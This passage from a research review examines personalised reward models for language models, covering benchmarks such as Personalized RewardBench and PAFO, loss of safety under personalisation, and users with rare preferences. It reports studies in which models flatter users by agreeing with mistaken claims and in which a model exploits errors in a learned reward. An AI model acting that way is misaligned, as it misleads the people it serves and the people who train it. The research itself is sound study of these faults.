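| Paper titles | 42.5 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 45.9 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 49.7 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Paper abstracts | 33.1 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 41.1 |
| Reddit posts | 24.7 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Product reviews | 29.2 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 40.5 |

On all six tasks, PAD did better than the unpersonalised model but worse than using retrieved texts. The gains are encouraging because PAD's original experiments covered named qualities, not individual writers. But on product reviews PAD gained only 1.6 points, while retrieved texts added 10.6. PAD had less information, since it received a summary and the other method received complete reviews. Giving the base model the same summary, without the past texts, would be a fairer test of whether the reward model adds anything to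 prompting.

CARD's results are better evidence that token-level steering can help. CARD sorts users into clusters and tunes a small LoRA adapter for each cluster. It then learns a 128-number vector for each user, which rescales features of the model's internal state. CARD uses the rescaled features to adjust the score of each likely next token. The training pairs contrast the user's text with the cluster model's text for the same prompt. Both texts are on the right topic, so unlike in Pref-LaMP, the reward has to learn how the user's writing differs from the model's. On headlines, adding the user vectors to the cluster models raised ROUGE-1 from 14.8 to 21.8.

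However, the vectors might also capture how human headlines generally differ from generated ones. Swapping the vectors between users would show how much of the gain is specific to each user. It is also unclear whether CARD's prompts included the user's history. The method's equations include it, but the paper also claims that CARD keeps raw user data out of the prompt. If the prompts did include it, the results show that steering can add to in-context learning, but not that it can replace it.

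Song and colleagues also asked people to rate how personal the texts were, and the ratings cast doubt on ROUGE-1. On headlines, titles and tweets, the cluster models without user vectors scored only 0.1 to 0.3 ROUGE-1 points above the unpersonalised model, but their human ratings were 70% to 94% higher. For paper titles, raters even scored CARD's output 10.5% above the real titles. People evidently notice improvements that ROUGE-1's word-overlap count doesn't capture, so the equal ROUGE-1 scores on Pref-LaMP don't prove that the titles were equally good.

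### A benchmark that claims to predict the text

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about reward accuracy. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question has a rubric listing what that user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that follows the rubric and a rejected one that deliberately avoids it. Five annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote those with problems.

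The two responses were meant to differ only in how well they suit the user. On the personal rubric, the chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. But the rejected responses also scored lower on general quality. For helpfulness, for example, they scored 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A reward model that has no information about the user can therefore pick the chosen response more often than chance.

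In the main test, the reward models had no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 67% to 74% of pairs, depending on the subject, and GPT-5.1 on 65% to 71%. These figures show how well a model can guess what most people would want, not how well it can use a user's history. When Gemini 3 Flash received both the user's profile and the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding out what the user wants.

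Giving general reward models the user's past questions directly made them less accurate. Using a separate model trained to turn those questions into a rubric restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without the questions. Past questions are harder to use than past titles because they show a person's interests but contain no examples of a good answer.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts the quality of new text. They used each of six general reward models to guide a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, first by choosing the best of 16 responses and then through PPO training. A larger language model scored the results against each user's rubric. The table shows averages across the three subjects, and the accuracies were again measured without a user profile.

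| Reward model | Accuracy | Rubric score, best of 16 | Rubric score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

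The most accurate reward model also led to the best text, but the least accurate one came a close second in both tests. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and rubric score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. If accuracy and rubric score were unrelated, six models would still show a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time by chance. Ma and colleagues defend their ranking by saying they measured each model's accuracy on many pairs, but that doesn't make up for having only six models.

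The PPO results are also unstable. The researchers removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and two of the six runs ended with a lower average score than the untrained model.

The two studies' results don't conflict much, although their conclusions are opposite. On the Kendall scale, the correlations in the table are 0.20 and 0.33, close to the 0.08 to 0.31 that Rezk and colleagues found between reward accuracy and policy accuracy on TLDR. Both sets of results are compatible with a weak relationship or with none. The studies also tested different kinds of reward, since Rezk and colleagues studied personalised rewards that steer single tokens, while Ma and colleagues studied general rewards for whole responses. Personalized RewardBench provides some evidence for best-of-N, because selection with each of the six reward models produced responses that met the rubrics better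 than a single response did.

### Choosing among personalised responses

A system can also put the user's history in the prompt and then use a reward model to choose among the responses. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied this combination in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, using a 7-billion-parameter base model that wrote 64 responses to each request. They first measured how much the result would improve on a single response if the system could pick the one closest to a reference text, which it can't do in practice. General reward models with 8 billion parameters achieved at most 23% of that improvement. Some of it is unreachable because one of the 64 responses may match the reference's wording by luck.

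The paper's alternative is a small ranking network, usually with 2.8 million parameters. It takes the base model's internal representations of the request, the user's profile and the response as input, and learns to predict how much the response overlaps with the reference text. The paper calls the ranker "factorized" because it separates understanding the text from scoring it. Unlike the factorised rewards in LoRe and PReF, it has no user-specific preference weights.

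The researchers compared this ranker with personalised reward models on XRec, a dataset of explanations of why a product or place suits a particular user. The reward models adapted to each user from pairs of generated explanations, with the one closer to that user's reference text labelled as preferred. One of these models, GPO, is a network that reads a user's labelled examples and predicts how the user would score new responses. The table shows how closely the explanations selected by each method matched the references, measured by ROUGE-L out of 100.

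| Selection method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 26.90 | 19.57 | 17.43 |
| Small ranker | 26.41 | 19.06 | 16.85 |
| VPL | 26.28 | 19.16 | 16.97 |
| PAL | 25.96 | 19.02 | 16.14 |
| PReF | 25.98 | 17.91 | 15.26 |
| LoRe | 25.03 | 17.98 | 15.44 |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 19.62 | 16.87 | 13.81 |
| LLM judge, no persona | 20.33 | 16.77 | 13.78 |

GPO scored highest, and the small ranker did about as well as VPL without needing labelled pairs from each user. All the trained methods did better than the LLM judges, whose choices were close to random. But almost none of this advantage came from information about the individual user. When the researchers replaced each user's fitted weights or examples with another person's, the scores changed by at most 0.08 points.

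Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain that the profile was already in the base model's prompt, so all 64 responses reflected it before selection began. The reward models had learned which kinds of explanation tend to resemble the reference texts, and this applied equally well to every user. A personalised reward model could therefore improve on a personalised prompt without adding any personalisation of its own. The swap is a simple check for this and could be applied to most methods that fit weights to a user.

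The choice of measure matters here too. On the questions from Personalized RewardBench, using general reward models to choose among 64 responses did no better than generating a single response, even though best-of-16 had clearly improved rubric scores in another experiment. The two experiments used different base models, but also different measures. The best-of-64 experiment counted words shared with a reference answer written by Gemini 3 Flash, while the best-of-16 experiment checked whether the response covered what the user wanted.

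Ma, Zhang and Zhao also used their ranker to steer the base model whenever its next-token prediction was uncertain. On most of the nine datasets, steering was only about as good as choosing the best of one to four finished responses. It beat choosing the best of 64 on tweets, but on news headlines it scored 13.6, while a single unsteered response scored 14.4.

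## Effects on safety and on users with minority preferences

Fitting a reward model to one person's choices can change how it scores accuracy, safety and other standards the person wasn't thinking about. A single shared reward model avoids this but serves people with unusual tastes badly.

### What a few choices leave open

Suppose a shared reward has two features, brevity with a weight of 0 and care (warnings and checks) with a weight of 1.5. A new user compares pairs of answers to three questions about films and recipes, where nobody needed a warning, and each time picks the answer that is 2 units briefer and 1 unit less careful. The developer fits the user's weights by logistic regression, with a penalty of strength $\beta=1$ on the squared distance from the shared weights.

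The last column of the table compares two answers to a different question, whether two medicines are safe to take together. One is 5 units briefer and 6 units less careful than the other.

| Weights (brevity, care) | Predicted chance of each recorded choice | Predicted chance of choosing the careless medical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: (0, 1.5) | 18% | under 1% |
| Fitted: (1.17, 0.92) | 81% | 59% |
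| Care held fixed: (1.46, 1.5) | 81% | 15% |

The model can fit the user's choices equally well with or without lowering the weight on care. The penalty is smaller if it lowers that weight, because small changes to two weights are penalised less than a large change to one. More choices about films would not correct this if the shorter answers were always the less careful ones. The user would have to compare answers that differ in care but not in length.

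*One Adapts to Any* likewise warns that rewards learned from limited, narrow feedback are more likely to be wrong, and that a language model trained to maximise them can exploit the errors.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured both the gains from personalisation and its side effects. They compared eight approaches:

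- an existing reward model without further training
- a model trained on pooled choices
- a separate model for each user
- a model with the user's ID in its prompt
- a language model that reads three of the user's past choices
- VPL
- GPO
- Personalized RM, which learns a vector for each user alongside a shared reward model

The table shows reward accuracy with the largest training sets.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which any users disagree | Pooled model | Separate models | Personalized RM |
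|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| Reddit TLDR | 5 real | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Personalisation helped most where users disagreed most. The P-SOUPS dataset gives its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so a pooled model can do no better than chance. On P-SOUPS, Personalized RM was 36 percentage points more accurate than the model with the user's ID in its prompt. It needed a lot of data, though, and with 1,000 training examples from P-SOUPS its accuracy was only 55%, compared with 74% for separate models.

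To measure side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on each dataset. They then tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is considered better for everyone.

| Reward model | Safety, P-SOUPS | Reasoning, P-SOUPS | Safety, PersonalLLM | Reasoning, PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
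| Pooled model | 70% | 58% | 83% | 75% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 70% | 54% | 83% | 75% |
| Separate models | 82% | 77% | 88% | 83% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that personalisation can reduce safety by up to 20%, but much of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, and contradictory labels may make it worse. The largest losses occurred in the pooled model, which isn't personalised, and in the model with user IDs, which had learned almost nothing about individual preferences. Separate models lost 10 points of safety on P-SOUPS, less than half as much, and none on Reddit TLDR.

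The 10-point loss still matters, because the P-SOUPS users differ only in taste and none of them asked for less safety. The loss might also be larger with models that fit each user more closely. The separate models in this experiment predicted only 66% of P-SOUPS choices correctly, compared with 80% in the main test.

Information about the user can weaken safety without any fine-tuning. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested chatbots that store harmless facts about their users. In most categories of harm, attempts to obtain a harmful answer succeeded more often with these chatbots than with one without memory. Detailed memories weakened safety more than abstract ones, which is a reason to give a model a short profile instead of a full history.

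### Keeping shared standards in place

Personalized RM keeps a shared term in its training loss. For a user $u$ and a generic user $u_0$, it minimises the average of

$$-\alpha\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x,u)-(1-\alpha)\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x,u_0).$$

The second term trains the model to predict everyone's choices without information about who made them. This worked well for accuracy, but Dong and colleagues give no RewardBench scores for the method, so its effect on safety is unknown. A shared term can protect only standards that appear in the training comparisons. If nobody compared a safe answer with a dangerous one, neither term prevents the reward for safety from drifting.

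Another remedy is a stronger pull towards the shared reward. In the example with films and medicines, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 keeps the weight on care at 1.31. However, the weight on brevity then rises only to 0.38, and the model gives each of the user's actual choices a probability of 37%. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) varies the strength of the pull during training. A separate safety model rates the risk of the current training example, and a higher rating pulls the model more strongly towards its starting point. The method is for general fine-tuning, but a personalised version could adapt freely to choices about films and cautiously to choices about medicines.

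A developer could also cap the personal part of the score. If the reward is a shared score plus a personal adjustment between $-c$ and $c$, the adjustment can change the gap between two responses by at most $2c$. With $c=1$, a user's history could reverse a shared gap of 1.5 but not a gap of 3. A gap of 3 corresponds to about 95% agreement, so the cap would protect standards that nearly everyone holds, but it would also overrule a user who sincerely disagrees with them. Neither Dong and colleagues nor *One Adapts to Any* tested a cap. *One Adapts to Any* suggests filtering personalised outputs through a shared safety model, but did not test that either.

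Researchers have tested remedies that act on the generated text. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) traces some factual errors to an overlap between how a language model represents the user and how it represents facts. Its method, FPPS, which adjusts the model during generation, substantially improved factual accuracy while keeping the answers personal. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a success only if it is both accurate and suited to the user. Its two-stage method, Pref-Aligner, improved results on this measure by an average of 25%. These gains suggest that accuracy and personalisation are compatible, but they don't show how to train a personalised reward model that accounts for both.

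### Agreement with the user over accuracy

A user who likes kind answers may often choose answers that agree with them. A reward model fitted to those choices could favour agreement even when the user is wrong, a fault known as sycophancy. No one appears to have measured this directly in reward models fitted to individual users, but there is evidence from LLM judges, user profiles in the prompt and choices pooled across users.

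*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a fault only if the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 20%, with no difference in the rest. This 8-point margin rose to 23 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, the less agreeable response led by 2 points for such claims.

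Whether people's choices reward flattery therefore depends on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to judge. A pooled reward averages these differences, whereas a personalised one could lead a model to give the most flattery to users whose choices favour it most.

The second experiment tested rewards from LLM judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Another language model wrote scoring criteria for each value and for its opposite. The criteria for supportiveness, for example, penalised responses that challenged the user's position. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with these rewards, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for the selected values and 36.9% for their opposites. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some led to more inappropriate agreement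 than their opposites and others led to less.

The effect is small, and the experiment was designed to find one, but it is relevant to P-Check and P-GenRM, which also score responses with criteria written by a language model. If a persona described a user as wanting encouragement, either method could turn that into a criterion that penalises responses for correcting the user.

Profiles in the prompt had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models questions designed to invite agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user who was asking. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. *Interaction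 Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, but found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1, so knowing about the user does not always lead to the problem.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings-based reward was not personalised to each user, but adding a personal reward to a shared one could weaken the shared one in the same way.

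### Users whose preferences are rare

In Dong and colleagues' PersonalLLM experiment, one of the eight simulated users, user 8, agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The table compares reward accuracy for this user with the average for the other seven.

| Method | User 8 | Other seven users |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 40% | 65% |
| Pooled model | 35% | 77% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
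| Personalized RM | 57% | 88% |
| Separate models | 71% | 82% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

Training on everyone's choices improved the reward for the other users but made it worse for user 8. The reward was 35% accurate for this user, who would be better served by a random choice between two responses. VPL's accuracy was identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, perhaps because its encoder had stopped distinguishing between users, although the paper may also contain a copying error. Personalized RM was the best method for most of the other users, but its shared term may have held it back for user 8. GPO was the most accurate method for user 8 but fell below 50% accuracy for two others.

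Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tried to help minorities without making the reward worse for the majority. PAFO uses group labels in training but not afterwards:

1. It trains a personalised reward model on everyone's choices. The model receives a learned vector for each user's ID and some responses that the user liked before.
2. It continues training a copy of this model on each minority group's choices alone. Each copy becomes a specialist for its group, and the original model serves as the majority's specialist.
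3. It trains a final model, starting from one of the minority specialists. For each pair, this model learns from the user's actual choice and from the probability that the specialist for the user's group assigns to it.

Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on two simulated populations. In their version of PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15 users out of 100 whose choices the others agree with least. In DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five writing styles: 60% prefer the academic style, 25% prefer the business style, and 5% prefer each of the three minority styles.

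| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Personalised, as in step 1 | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, minority choices count more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialists | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
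| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Most of the minority's gain over the pooled model comes from personalisation itself, since the model from step 1 already closes most of the gap. PAFO adds about 5 points for minorities on both datasets. Giving minority choices more weight does almost as well. On PersonalLLM, PAFO's lead over that method is 5 correct answers out of 300, which could be chance. Its advantage is clearer on DSP, where the extra weight lowered the majority's score by 2 points and PAFO didn't lower it at all. Both methods remain well below the specialists for minority users, so combining everyone in one model still puts those users at a disadvantage.

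PAFO doesn't need a group label to make predictions, but it does need a vector learned from the user's choices. Every test user had also supplied 20 training choices, so this vector could already indicate which group the user belonged to. A new user with a rare preference would have no such vector, and the experiments don't cover that case. Zhao and colleagues also assume that preferences stay the same over time, and they didn't have people check the results.

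### How far personalisation should go

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) argues that shared standards exclude people and that personalisation needs limits. Developers have usually relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who follow rules set by a few researchers. A model trained this way can describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. Personalisation could make room for other cultures and values without making one of them the default for everyone.

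The researchers also list risks such as loss of privacy, dependence on the chatbot and political polarisation. They point out that a system may learn preferences from people's behaviour that those people would not endorse on reflection. Someone may keep choosing answers that confirm their opinions without wanting a chatbot that always confirms them.

They propose three levels of control, in which a lower level can't override a higher one:

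- **Law** rules out some content for everyone, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide.
- **Company policy** covers content that is legal but risky or disputed. One company might allow a chatbot to take far-left or far-right positions, while another permits only centrist ones.
- **The user** decides the rest, such as reading level, style and what the system remembers.

A weighted sum of rewards can't enforce this order by itself. If a forbidden response loses 10 points but gains 12 from the user's preferences, it still ends up 2 points ahead. The legal limits therefore need a filter outside the reward, or a cap that keeps the personal part of the reward too small to outweigh them.

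Sycophancy is harder to fit into this scheme. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief about their own health usually breaks no law, so the company would decide whether to allow it. That leaves much of the power with developers, whose control over shared standards Kirk and colleagues criticise. But if more were left to users, the people whom the defaults serve badly would have to do the most work to correct those defaults.
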